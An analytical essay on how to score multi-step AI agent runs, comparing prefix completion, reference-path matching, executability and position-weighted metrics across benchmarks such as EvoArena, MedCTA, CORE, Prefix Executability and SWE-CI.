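*EvoArena* shows how much results depend on whether a chain score gives credit for a prefix. Xu and colleagues built three sets of chains. The terminal set has 89 command-line tasks, each changed over four or five versions, for instance by moving an output file or tightening permissions. The software set has 50 chains of 5 to 15 code updates. Some updates appear in several chains, so the set's 493 subtasks contain only 145 different updates. The third set has 505 multiple-choice questions about a user's changing preferences, divided into 313 chains.

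For each set, they report step accuracy (the share of all subtasks solved) and chain accuracy. On terminal tasks and preference questions, an agent gets credit for a chain only if it solves every subtask. On software tasks, chain accuracy is prefix completion. The caption of the main results table gives the all-or-nothing definition for every set, but the software results fit the prefix definition because they include 12.2% and 14.7%, and an all-or-nothing score over 50 chains could only be a multiple of 2%.

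On terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 had higher step accuracy than Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.8% vs. 53.8%), but Gemini completed more chains (39.3% vs. 31.8%). About three quarters of the subtasks Gemini solved were in chains it completed, compared with about half for GPT-5.5. If outcomes within a chain were independent, GPT-5.5 would have completed only about 10% of chains and Gemini about 5%. Both completed far more, probably because all versions of a task share the same goal. These averages don't show which model had longer correct prefixes. GPT-5.5 may often have failed the first version and solved the next four, or solved the first four and failed the last, and the all-or-nothing score counts both as failures.

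On preference questions the two measures are close (40.0% and 37.5% for GPT-5.5), as one would expect when chains average only 1.6 questions.

For software tasks, Xu and colleagues restore the reference code after every update, so neither a bug nor a clumsy solution that passed its tests can affect later updates.

| Model | Software step accuracy | Software chain accuracy (prefix completion) |
|---|---|---|
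| GPT-5.5 | 49.7% | 12.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.4% | 14.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 34.9% | 9.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.2% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.7% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemma4-31B | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Average | 27.9% | 10.0% |

GPT-5.5 solved more than four times as many updates as Qwen3.6-27B, but the two models have the same prefix completion. Qwen's chain accuracy is also higher than its step accuracy. This is possible because every chain counts equally towards average chain accuracy, while longer chains count for more in step accuracy. Within a single chain, chain accuracy can't be higher, because the steps in the prefix are all among those the agent passed.

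The formula for expected length suggests that Qwen's result is the unusual one. If GPT-5.5 had a constant 49.7% chance of solving each update, its expected prefix completion would be about 11.5%, close to its actual score. For Qwen the figure would be about 1.5%, far below the 12.2% it achieved. Qwen may have solved mostly early updates, or its successes may have clustered in a few chains. These calculations are tentative, because the paper's appendix describes a different software set, with 48 chains of two to four updates.

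A change to an agent can raise prefix completion while lowering step accuracy. Xu and colleagues added a memory that records how the agent's earlier notes changed and why. On software tasks, Kimi's step accuracy fell from 30.2% to 27.6%, but its prefix completion rose from 8.5% to 12.1%. The memory apparently helped Kimi get further before its first failure but led to fewer successes afterwards. Qwen's step accuracy did not change, and its prefix completion fell from 12.2% to 10.1%, though the results table lists this drop as a gain.

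### Correct steps and correct answers

A model can give a correct final answer even if some of its steps were wrong. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each step combines two earlier numbers, and the model must report the last result. The average share of correct final answers fell from 63% on the shortest procedures to 20% on the longest.

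The researchers also measured prefix completion for the ten models that usually wrote out their working, and it fell from 88.8% to 28.4%. They judged each step by applying the operation to the numbers the model had written, so an early mistake would not make a correct later calculation look wrong. The prefix still ends at the first mistake, but this rule helps to identify its cause.

Prefix completion fell sharply on longer procedures, but the average prefix grew from about 4.4 steps to about 27. A constant success rate of 96% per step would give a completion of 88.8% on 5 steps and about 25% on 95 steps, and the models did slightly better than that on the longest procedures. The fall in completion is therefore not evidence that longer procedures made individual steps harder, though they may have, since averages over ten models can hide such changes.

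The models also ranked differently on prefix completion and final answers. Sarvam-30B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B had almost the same prefix completion, at 42.2% and 42.3%, but Nemotron gave the right answer in 33.8% of cases and Sarvam in only 12.1%. When Sarvam showed its working and got every step right, it still gave the right answer less than half the time. Across the study, models often failed because they gave no answer in the required format. An evaluator who scored only the steps would miss these failures, unless giving a readable answer counted as a final subtask.

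A model can also make a mistake and still get the right answer. In one of the procedures, the fourth of five steps calculates a number that the last step does not use. If a model gets only that number wrong, its answer is correct but its prefix completion is 60%. For seven of the ten models, 12% to 20% of examples had a correct answer despite an incorrect step. Some of these mistakes were probably rounding errors.

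Prefix completion depends heavily on how strictly the evaluator checks each step. Panda and colleagues accepted a step if it was within about 0.1% of the correct value. When they allowed 1%, Magistral-Small-2509 moved from behind Qwen3-14B to well ahead of it with the same output. Its prefix completion rose from 51.7% to 85.1%, while Qwen3-14B's rose from 55.9% to 67.4%.

Any unreliable check has a similar effect. Suppose an agent does everything right, but each of ten checks has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting a failure. On average, the agent would lose 0.2 from its count of passed subtasks but more than 1 from its prefix length.

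### What happens after an early slip

Agent B illustrates the main drawback of prefix scores, because one early failure costs it the credit for seven later successes. Defenders can reply that later work is often worthless when it depends on the subtask that failed. In one *CALVIN* chain, the robot has to open a drawer, push a block into it and then pick the block up from inside. If the drawer stays closed, the robot cannot carry out the next two instructions.

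In other chains, the steps depend less on each other. Another *CALVIN* chain begins with turning on a light, which the robot does not need to move the blocks afterwards. If it misses the button, the run ends with a prefix length of 0, even though it might have completed the other four instructions.

The dependence can also vary within a single job. B's failed address update spoiled only the two letters it sent later. The other five subtasks B passed after the failure did not use the address, so the customer could still benefit from them. The reply justifies giving no credit for the two letters, but the prefix score also gives no credit for the other five subtasks.

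The case for prefix counting is weaker still for the software part of *EvoArena*, where many updates are largely unrelated and each one starts from correct code. Roughly three quarters of the updates GPT-5.5 solved came after its first failure in the chain, so a prefix count would exclude them.

A better argument for the prefix score in this case is that it measures how much work the agent gets through before it first needs help. This matters if a person has to step in whenever the agent fails. GPT-5.5 would typically need help after one or two updates. A maintainer who reviews every update anyway would learn more from the model's step accuracy, which is almost 50%.

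Prefix length also gives no credit for recovery. If agents A and C were both working from their own earlier results, a user might value C's ability to continue after a failure more than A's longer correct prefix, but A scores 6 and C scores 1.

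## Judging a prefix by a reference path or by whether its actions work

The length of a correct prefix depends on how the evaluator defines "correct". Some evaluators compare each action with a reference path, a solution worked out beforehand. Others check only whether each action can run in the state the agent has reached.

In the example of the customer who has moved and wants to settle her bill, each tool call is a subtask. The reference path is to look up her record, update the address, take the payment and notify her. If an agent takes the payment before it updates the address, the customer still gets what she asked for, because neither action depends on the other. But the agent's second action differs from the reference path, so the matching prefix is one action out of four. The executable prefix is four out of four, because every action runs.

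Suppose another agent follows the reference order but charges her $500 instead of $50. If the payment system accepts any amount, the executable prefix is again four out of four, while matching both actions and inputs against the reference gives only two. Executability is too lenient here, just as matching was too strict with the first agent.

### Matching the tools in a reference path

A comparison with a reference path can be strict or lenient. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw*, report four such comparisons for agents that analyse satellite images. The any-order score is the share of the reference tools that the agent used at any point. The in-order score checks for the reference tools in sequence but ignores other calls in between. The exact-match score compares the two sequences position by position and stops at the first mismatch. The parameter score also stops at the first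 mismatch, but every input must match as well as the tool.

A third agent tries to update the address before opening the record, and the system rejects the call. The agent then completes all four actions in the reference order.

| Agent | Any order | In order | Exact match | Parameters | Executable prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays before updating the address | 4/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4/4 |
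| Charges the wrong amount | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 2/4 | 4/4 |
| Makes one rejected call, then finishes | 4/4 | 4/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/5 |

The run with the wrong amount gets full marks on all three scores based only on tools, and the agent that recovered gets zero on any score that stops at the first error.

RS-Claw is an agent that reads a tool's description only when it needs that description. The usual approach puts the descriptions of all 104 tools in the prompt. Liu and colleagues compared the two on 234 multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results for the model Qwen3-32b when it had to plan its own steps.

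| Score | All tools in the prompt | RS-Claw |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20.60% | 33.05% |
| Any order | 39.86% | 50.22% |
| In order | 22.14% | 32.06% |
| Exact match | 9.65% | 6.11% |
| Parameters | 8.51% | 4.97% |

RS-Claw answered more questions correctly and used more of the reference tools, but it left the reference path sooner. Anyone choosing between the two by exact match would have picked the worse one, although exact match and accuracy rose together with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The conflict between the two measures became more extreme when Liu and colleagues added 130 irrelevant tools. RS-Claw's exact-match score with Qwen3-32b fell to 1.0%, yet it still answered 28.3% of the questions correctly, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

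Using the right tools in the right order doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. One task was to calculate land temperatures from satellite data and then find the share of pixels above 305 kelvin. A simplified version of RS-Claw got 100% on both the any-order and in-order scores, but it ran the last tool on the raw satellite data instead of the calculated temperatures and reported 47.04% when the answer was 63.17%.

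### Clinical tasks with an approved path

A reference path is easier to defend when people need to know how the agent reached its answer. *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for medicine, where a doctor has to know what evidence supports a conclusion. Its 107 tasks are based on medical images and reports, and clinicians approved a reference path for each one. Each path has two to four tool calls, such as reading text in an image or searching the web.

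Hardly any agents stayed on these paths. The table shows how often selected models matched the first one, two and three steps, and their final-answer scores.

| Model | First step | First two steps | First three steps | Final-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.64% | 9.35% | 0.97% | 21.64 |
| GPT-4o | 32.71% | 17.76% | 1.94% | not in the main results |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.30% | 2.80% | 0% | 27.80 |
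| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.28% | 1.87% | 0% | 28.31 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 7.48% | 0.93% | 0% | 20.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.93% | 0% | 0% | 23.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 31.32 |

At most, about a third of runs got past the first step. The highest figure for the third step, 1.94%, is two tasks out of 103, where the 103 are presumably the tasks with at least three steps. Opus never began with the approved tool, but its answers scored almost as high as those of the best model, GPT-5.4, which scored 31.54.

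GPT-4o matched the first two steps almost twice as often as any other model. Ashraf and colleagues had used GPT-4o to draft tasks and paths, which people then corrected, so they kept its results out of the main ranking. A model may score higher against a reference path it helped to write, even after clinicians have approved the path.

Still, most of these agents had not found a better path when they left the reference one. In 64.2% of runs, the agent made an error in calling tools or formatting its output, and in 99.2% it made fewer calls than the reference path. Opus's score rose from 31.32 to 66.40 when Ashraf and colleagues supplied the right tool at each step, so the reference paths were useful to it. But they were not always necessary, since GPT-5.4 scored 60.74 when it answered from the images without any tools, nearly double its score as an agent.

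In this data, runs that stayed on the reference path had worse answers. Of the 36 runs that matched at least two steps, one had a correct answer (2.8%), compared with 10.7% of all runs in the same analysis. Ashraf and colleagues warn against a causal reading, since the tasks with long matching prefixes were also among the hardest. The comparison also calls for caution because the survival figures imply that 29 of the 36 runs came from just two models, GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-9B.

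### A map of all the valid paths

A reference can allow more than one correct path. *CORE* (Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis, 2025) describes each task with a deterministic finite automaton, a map of the possible states and the actions allowed in each. In the customer's case, the map would branch once her record was open. One branch would update the address first and the other would take the payment first, and they would rejoin before the notification. Any route from the start to an end state is valid.

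If the agent tries an action the map does not allow in the current state, CORE records the call as "harmful" and leaves the state unchanged, so a later valid action can still make progress. This label covers pointless repetitions as well as dangerous moves. CORE then removes permitted actions that changed nothing, such as extra look-ups, and scores the rest.

One of its five scores, Prefix Criticality, gives early harmful calls a larger penalty:

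PrefixCrit = 1 − [(1 − β)/(1 − β^*N*)] × Σ *m*ₖβ^*k*, for *k* = 0 to *N* − 1.

*N* is the number of actions that remain, and *m*ₖ is 1 if action *k* was harmful and 0 otherwise. The constant β lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller β puts more of the penalty on the earliest actions. The fraction in front scales the score so that it is 1 if no action was harmful and 0 if all were.

In one example, an agent has to send an urgent message but sends it three times. With β = 0.5, the three actions have weights of 57%, 29% and 14%. The first message is valid and the other two are harmful, so the score is 0.571. With only one harmful call, the score would be 0.43 if that call came first and 0.86 if it came last.

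Unlike prefix length, Prefix Criticality therefore keeps counting after the first error. It also does not measure progress, because an agent that takes one valid action and then quits scores 1. It can also hide many late errors. Michelakis and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B made 4.13 harmful calls per run and GPT-4o-mini made 2.05, but Qwen had the slightly higher Prefix Criticality (0.845 vs. 0.834). Qwen's runs were more than twice as long, which gave it more room to make late errors.

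The map can include rules that the software does not enforce. In one task, the agent must enforce a policy only after checking that it is part of the terms of service. One agent enforced the policy without checking. The policy was part of the terms, so the final state was correct, but CORE counted the unchecked enforcement as harmful. Across all the legal compliance tasks, the final state was correct in every case, but Prefix Criticality averaged only 0.53.

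This takes extra work, because Michelakis and colleagues had to verify a separate map for every prompt. If they had overlooked a valid route, an agent that took it would have lost marks for causing harm.

### Counting calls until the first rejection

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks whether calls are executable, without using reference paths or maps. A call is executable if the tool is available, the inputs have the right form, any values it refers to exist, its preconditions hold and the environment accepts it. A fixed program makes these checks, so the result does not depend on an AI judge. The program stops at the first rejected call but keeps the rest of the run to determine whether the agent eventually succeeded.

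Three invented runs show how their measures work.

| Run | Calls in order | Task completed | First-error depth | Share of calls before the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | accepted, accepted | Yes | 3 | 100% |
| Q | rejected, accepted, accepted | Yes | 1 | 0% |
| R | accepted, accepted, accepted, rejected | No | 4 | 75% |

- First-error depth is the position of the first rejected call. If there is none, it is the number of calls plus one, which is why P gets 3. The executable prefix is always one shorter than this depth.
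- The prefix executability curve gives, for each depth *k*, the share of all runs that made at least *k* calls and had none of the first *k* rejected. Here it is 67% at depths 1 and 2, 33% at depth 3 and 0% at depth 4.
- The trajectory executability rate is the share of runs without any rejected call. Only P qualifies, so it is 33%.
- The normalised area averages the last column of the table, (first-error depth − 1) divided by the number of calls. It comes to 58%.
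- The recovery rate is the share of runs with a rejected call that still completed the task. Q did and R did not, so it is 50%.

The curve is a survival curve, except that a run also drops out when it finishes, so P counts as zero at depth 3 even though it made no errors. On one benchmark, the curve for a GPT-5.4 agent fell from 95% at depth 2 to 69% at depth 3, mostly because runs had ended; 94% of its runs had no rejected call. Rezaeian and colleagues therefore also define a version that divides by the number of runs that reached each depth.

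The normalised area resembles prefix completion, but its denominator is the number of calls the agent made rather than the number the task required, so an agent that makes one valid call and then quits scores 100%. An agent that makes no calls doesn't score 100% unless the task can be done without tools, because Rezaeian and colleagues treat its inaction as a single failed action.

### Success with and without a rejected call

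Every successful run either had no rejected call or recovered from one. The rate of complete success is therefore

*S* = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*,

where *q* is the trajectory executability rate, *s* is the success rate among runs without a rejected call, and *r* is the recovery rate. In the invented example, *S* = (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. The formula holds for any set of runs that contains both kinds, and it needs no assumption about independence.

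Rezaeian and colleagues applied these measures to 564 tasks. They took 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models call software functions correctly, and 200 from ToolSandbox, where calls change a simulated environment. The other 164 were airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Three models attempted every task once with each of four methods, for 6,768 runs.

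The simplest method, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second method, the agent writes a plan first but does not have to follow it. In the third, the plan guides the agent's actions, but nothing checks the plan. In the fourth, a model checks the plan for missing tools, invalid inputs and unmet preconditions before the agent acts, and sends a faulty plan back for revision.

The model Llama-4 Maverick, working from an unchecked plan on BFCL, produced the most striking result. Only 10 of its 200 runs had no rejected call, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 also succeeded, a recovery rate of about 73%. The executability rate was therefore 10/200 = 0.05, while complete success was

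*S* = (0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × 0.726) ≈ 0.74.

93% of the successful runs recovered from at least one rejected call. With a checked plan, the same model succeeded only slightly more often, in 79% of runs, but its executability rate was 88%. The pattern was similar in other settings.

| Benchmark and model | Unchecked plan: no rejected call | Unchecked plan: success | Checked plan: no rejected call | Checked plan: success |
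|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, GPT-5.4 | 47% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| BFCL, GPT-4.1 | 35% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| BFCL, Llama-4 Maverick | 5% | 74% | 88% | 79% |
| ToolSandbox, GPT-5.4 | 48% | 69% | 94% | 63% |

GPT-5.4's success rate on BFCL was 94% with either plan, but about half of its runs with an unchecked plan hit an error along the way, which only the executability rate shows. On ToolSandbox, GPT-5.4 succeeded less often with the checked plan, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

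Recovery rates are harder to compare between agents, because an agent that avoids simple mistakes can have a low rate if only the hard ones are left. On BFCL, among runs that had a rejected call, GPT-5.4 recovered in 88% of 106 runs with an unchecked plan and in none of 12 with a checked one. The second group is small, and the check may have removed the errors that were easiest to repair, so the difference doesn't show that checking made GPT-5.4 worse at repairing errors.

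### Checking the plan in customer-service tasks

On τ³-bench, checking the plan before acting brought no consistent benefit. In the table, "executable" is the share of runs without a rejected call.

| Method | GPT-5.4: executable | GPT-5.4: success | GPT-4.1: executable | GPT-4.1: success | Llama-4: executable | Llama-4: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 95% | 43% | 84% | 46% | 52% | 18% |
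| Optional plan | 94% | 46% | 82% | 51% | 55% | 18% |
| Unchecked plan | 93% | 51% | 79% | 49% | 60% | 18% |
| Checked plan | 93% | 46% | 81% | 45% | 51% | 14% |

Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty, which is about ±8 percentage points for most of the success rates. GPT-5.4 had little room to improve its executability, but that can't explain the result for Llama, which had plenty of room and did worst with the checked plan. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that plans go out of date in these tasks because the customer's replies and the agent's own actions keep changing the situation.

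In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 started each task from the same plan and only the checking varied. With GPT-5.4 as the checker and up to five attempts at a plan, the executability rate rose by 0.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.8 to 3.0). The checking added about 40,700 tokens and 177 seconds per task. When the weaker GPT-4.1 did the checking, complete success fell by 8.5 points. Even on BFCL and ToolSandbox, part of the benefit may come from the extra computation that checking requires, since the study did not isolate that effect.

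The τ³-bench results also show that checking only whether calls execute can miss many failures. GPT-5.4 with ReAct had no rejected calls in 155 of its 164 runs, but only about 44% of those 155 succeeded, so most of its failures involved no rejected calls.

### Errors the software rejects and errors it accepts

Whether a rejected call should count as a fault depends partly on its consequences. Rezaeian and colleagues describe an agent that has to delete a contact and enters a phone number where the tool needs an identifier. The tool rejects the call and nothing changes. The agent then searches for the contact, finds the identifier and deletes the right entry. This is run Q in the earlier example, where the task is complete but the executable prefix is zero.

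The first attempt was arguably sensible exploration. It did no damage, and the run took three calls instead of two. Programmers often run code to see what error it gives, and an agent that never risked a rejected call might spend more time on precautions than it saved.

The case for calling the rejected deletion a fault is stronger where failed attempts cause further problems. A bank may lock an account after several failed requests, or a rejected transaction may require staff to step in. The agent could also have looked up the identifier first. Prefix Criticality allows a compromise, because if the map treats the rejected deletion as harmful and the search as a harmless look-up, the run scores 0.33 with β = 0.5, instead of zero.

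The result also depends on how strictly the software checks inputs. If the contact tool had accepted phone numbers, the same first call would have worked and the run would have been fully executable. An agent can therefore look less reliable on a stricter system, even though that system is safer to use.

Errors that the software accepts may be more dangerous than those it rejects. The system accepted every call from the agent that charged $500. The software rejected some calls from the agent that measured the wrong satellite file, but it accepted the one that produced the wrong answer. Rezaeian and colleagues say that an executable run can still be unsafe, violate someone's privacy or go against what the user wanted.

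A correct final state doesn't rule out such errors either. Michelakis and colleagues describe an agent that transfers money to the wrong place and then reverses the transfer. The bank accepts both transactions and the final balance is right, so the run could get full marks for executability and complete success. But if the connection had failed between the two transfers, the money would have stayed in the wrong account. Checking the run against a map of valid paths would catch the first transfer, if the map's author had excluded it.

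## The case for giving later successes more weight

A prefix score gives agent B no credit for the seven subtasks it passed after its only failure. A position-weighted success rate counts every subtask an agent passes and gives later ones more weight. The usual argument for this weighting is that late subtasks show whether an agent still works well after a long stretch of its own work, which people want to know before they give it a long job.

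### Uniform, linear and geometric weights

The score is a weighted mean of the outcome vector:

*W* = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is the outcome at position *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. Uniform weights (*w*ᵢ = 1) give the plain share of subtasks passed. Linear weights (*w*ᵢ = *i*) make the tenth subtask count ten times as much as the first. Geometric weights (*w*ᵢ = γ^*i*) multiply the weight by a constant γ from one position to the next. With γ = 2, each subtask outweighs all the earlier ones put together.

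| Agent | Outcome vector | Uniform | Linear | Geometric, γ = 1.2 | Geometric, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1111110000 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| B | 1101111111 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| C | 1011011010 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| D | 1111111110 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The ten linear weights add up to 55. B loses 3/55 of the score for failing the third subtask, while D loses 10/55 for failing the tenth, so B now leads. On prefix completion, D had 90% and B only 20%. A drops from second place to last, behind C, because its four failures all come at the end.

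B's lead depends on its early failure having no later effects. If the failed subtask was the address update, and it also made the letters at subtasks 7 and 9 wrong, B's vector becomes 1101110101 and its linear score falls to 0.65, below D's. Late weighting therefore penalises an early error much more when it causes later failures, whereas a prefix score is the same in both cases.

### What the gap between two weightings measures

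If the agent passes subtask *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, its expected score is Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ. When the probability is the same *p* at every position, the weights cancel and the expected score is *p*. An agent with a constant 0.90 chance of success therefore has an expected score of 0.90 under every weighting in the table. This holds even if the outcomes within a run depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. Prefix completion and complete success do not have this property.

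Apart from chance, then, a late-weighted score can differ from the uniform score *U* only if success is more likely at some positions than at others. The difference is

*W* − *U* = Cov(*w*, *p*) / *w̄*,

where *w̄* is the mean weight. The covariance is the mean of the products *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ minus the product of the two means. It is positive if the agent does better where the weights are high. The same formula works for a single run, with outcomes in place of probabilities. For agent A with linear weights, the mean of the products is 2.1 and the product of the means is 5.5 × 0.60 = 3.3, so the covariance is −1.2. Dividing by 5.5 gives −0.22, which is the gap between 0.38 and 0.60.

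If the success rate changes by a constant amount *b* from one subtask to the next, the expected linear score minus the expected uniform score is *b*(*n* − 1)/6. Linear weights therefore separate the two agents from the discussion of step reliability, one whose chance of success stays at 0.80 and one whose chance falls from 0.98 to 0.62. Both have an expected uniform score of 0.80, but their expected linear scores are 0.80 and 0.74.

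A gap of 0.06 is too small to detect in one run. If outcomes are independent, the constant-rate agent's gap in a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.07 from chance alone. Averaging over 20 runs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.015, and the decline would then be clear.

The gap between the linearly weighted and uniform scores can also hide a change in the success rate. A run of 1110000111 scores 0.60 under both weightings because the early and late successes balance out. A plot of the success rate at each position would show the dip in the middle.

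More seriously, the property fails if the evaluator stops each run at the first failure and counts the remaining subtasks as zeros. The agent with a constant 0.90 chance would then score 0.59 with uniform weights and 0.50 with linear weights. The linear score is lower only because fewer runs reach the later positions, but the difference looks like a decline in the agent's performance. To use late weights, the evaluator therefore needs to let the agent attempt every subtask.

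### Thirty steps of a simple machine

*Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) used linear weights to score language models on Turing Machine Bench. The models simulate a tag system, a very simple kind of computer that works on a queue of symbols. At each step, the machine reads the first symbol, appends the symbols that a rule assigns to it, and deletes the first two symbols in the queue. For example, if the queue is BAEEC and the rule for B is to append D, the next queue is EECD.

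The test runs 100 such machines for up to 30 steps, and 11 of them halt early. The model writes out the queue after every step. Wu and colleagues calculate the share of correct queues at each step, then average these shares with uniform weights and with linear weights. They also report a pass rate, the share of machines simulated without any error.

| Model | Uniform | Linear | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
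| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.6% | 96.2% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.4% | 84.9% | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.1% | 78.1% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.7% | 45.7% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.6% | 29.6% | 19% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.2% | 34.3% | 12% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.2% | 32.6% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 18.4% | 10% |
| o3-mini | 37.1% | 30.5% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 8.3% | 7% |

All 35 models in the study scored lower with linear weights, so they all did worse on later steps. A steady fall from about 95% at the first step to about 80% at the last would produce DeepSeek-V3's gap of 2.5 points.

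Gemini 1.5 Pro leads o3-mini by three points with uniform weights, but o3-mini leads by twelve with linear weights. Gemini's lead could easily be chance on 100 machines, while o3-mini's is harder to dismiss. Gemini must have been better on early steps and o3-mini on late ones, which is a useful difference that neither the uniform score nor the pass rate would have revealed.

The size of the gap means little without the score itself. Qwen3-32B has a gap of 2.2 points, slightly smaller than DeepSeek-V3's, but it gets only about one queue in ten right to begin with, so it has little accuracy to lose.

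Giving later steps more weight doesn't make the score a better guide to complete success, either. Of the three models with uniform scores near 45%, Llama has the highest linear score and the lowest pass rate. One reason may be that a model can make a mistake and still get later steps right. For example, if it writes EACD instead of EECD, the next step reads only the E at the front and deletes the first two symbols. The wrong letter disappears and the following queue is correct, so the model loses credit for only one step even though it has failed the machine.

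The pass rate also includes the easier machines that halt early, and most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's ten passes were probably on these. Given its uniform score, ten full-length passes would have raised its linear score to about 21% or more, but it scored 18.4%.

Wu and colleagues found that pass rates on their test correlated strongly with scores on established reasoning benchmarks (0.88 across 12 models). Because the comparison used pass rates rather than linearly weighted scores, it is not evidence that linear weights predict performance elsewhere better than uniform weights do.

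### Twenty rounds of work on one codebase

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses geometric weights to measure how well agents maintain software. It takes 100 pairs of versions from the histories of 68 open-source Python projects. The later version in each pair is on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead of the earlier one. The agent starts from the earlier version and has up to 20 rounds to pass the tests that the later version passes.

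Two agents, normally based on the same model, work in rounds. In each round, an "architect" looks at the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a "programmer" changes the code to meet them without running the tests. The evaluator then runs the tests, and the next round starts from whatever code the programmer produced.

The score for each round is the normalised change. If *n*(*c*) is the number of tests that codebase *c* passes, *c*₀ is the starting version and *c*\* is the target version, then

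- *a*(*c*) = [*n*(*c*) − *n*(*c*₀)] / [*n*(*c*\*) − *n*(*c*₀)] if *c* passes at least as many tests as the starting version,
- *a*(*c*) = [*n*(*c*) − *n*(*c*₀)] / *n*(*c*₀) otherwise.

Suppose the starting version passes 200 tests and the target passes 250. A codebase that passes 230 scores 0.60, and one that passes 190 scores −0.05. The maximum is 1, and an agent that breaks every working test scores −1. Every ten tests above the starting total add 0.20, while every ten below it subtract only 0.05. Because only the total counts, a codebase with 30 newly passing tests and 30 newly broken ones scores 0, the same as untouched code.

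EvoScore is the weighted mean over the *N* rounds:

*e* = Σ γ^*i* *a*(*c*ᵢ) / Σ γ^*i*, with γ ≥ 1.

Chen and colleagues argue that poor design makes later changes harder, so later rounds show how maintainable the earlier code was. They tested 20 models from eight providers and found that the rankings shifted as γ grew. Models from MiniMax, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT series fell, Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose, and Claude and Doubao models moved little. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a difference between providers that favour quick gains and those that favour long-term maintainability, and conjecture that training strategies cause it.

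The shifts may have a simpler explanation. One agent might reach 0.80 in the first round and stay there, while another gains 0.05 every round and finishes at 1.00.

| γ | Fast start, then level | Steady climb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Very large | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The second agent overtakes the first as γ grows, although the first agent's code never got worse and was ahead for the first 15 rounds. A model can rise in the rankings because it starts slowly. To show that the slower starter's early code was easier to maintain, someone would have to give both codebases to a different programmer and compare how well the next changes went.

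A large γ is much easier to defend when the scores measure successive states of one codebase, as in EvoScore, than when they measure separate subtasks. In EvoScore, a test fixed in round 2 and never broken again adds to all 19 scores from then on. As γ grows, EvoScore approaches the score of the final codebase, which is what the user keeps and which contains whatever survives of the earlier work. With separate subtasks, the score approaches the result on the last subtask alone, so in the limit B would score 1 and D would score 0, whatever they did on the first nine.

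The solved rate is the share of tasks in which the agent ends up meeting every requirement. Chen and colleagues describe it as the limit of EvoScore for very large γ, but strictly the limit is the final normalised change. An agent that finishes every task at 0.90 would have a limiting EvoScore of 0.90 and a solved rate of zero. In their results, the solved rate was below 50% for most models, and it ranked the models in largely the same order as EvoScore did.

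The metric can also score an agent that finishes early below one that never finishes. Stronger models often finish before round 20 and stop, while weaker ones use all 20 rounds. Suppose an agent scores 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, then stops because it is done. If the average covers only the rounds that took place, as the formula reads, the agent gets 0.63 with γ = 1. A second agent that starts the same way but stays at 0.90 from the fourth round to the twentieth gets 0.84. Carrying the first agent's finished codebase forward to round 20 would raise its score to 0.93, above the second agent's.

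### Later subtasks that are harder or easier

A late-weighted score compares positions, but the subtasks at those positions may differ in difficulty. They almost certainly do in *SWE-CI*, where the architect is instructed to choose the changes that will fix the most failing tests, leaving the rest for later rounds. For every provider, the largest gains came in the first four rounds. Twelve of the 20 models broke working tests more often as the rounds went on. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because models resort to trial and error on the harder requirements.

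Later work was also harder in *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026), which asks agents to build 32 web applications through ten requests each. Later requests often need features from earlier ones, and agents did worse on those that depended on more earlier features or on a longer chain of them. Difficulty isn't quite uniform even in Turing Machine Bench, which applies the same rule-following operation at every step. In one of its examples, the queue grows from 4 symbols to 20 over 30 steps, so the model has five times as much to copy without a mistake.

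If later subtasks are harder, giving them more weight rewards harder work. But position is then only a proxy for difficulty, which an evaluator could weight directly. *PolyMath* (2025), a set of mathematics problems in several languages, sorts its problems into four difficulty levels with weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Readers can dispute those weights, but it is clear that they are meant to reward difficulty. Some milestone scores instead weight each subtask by its importance.

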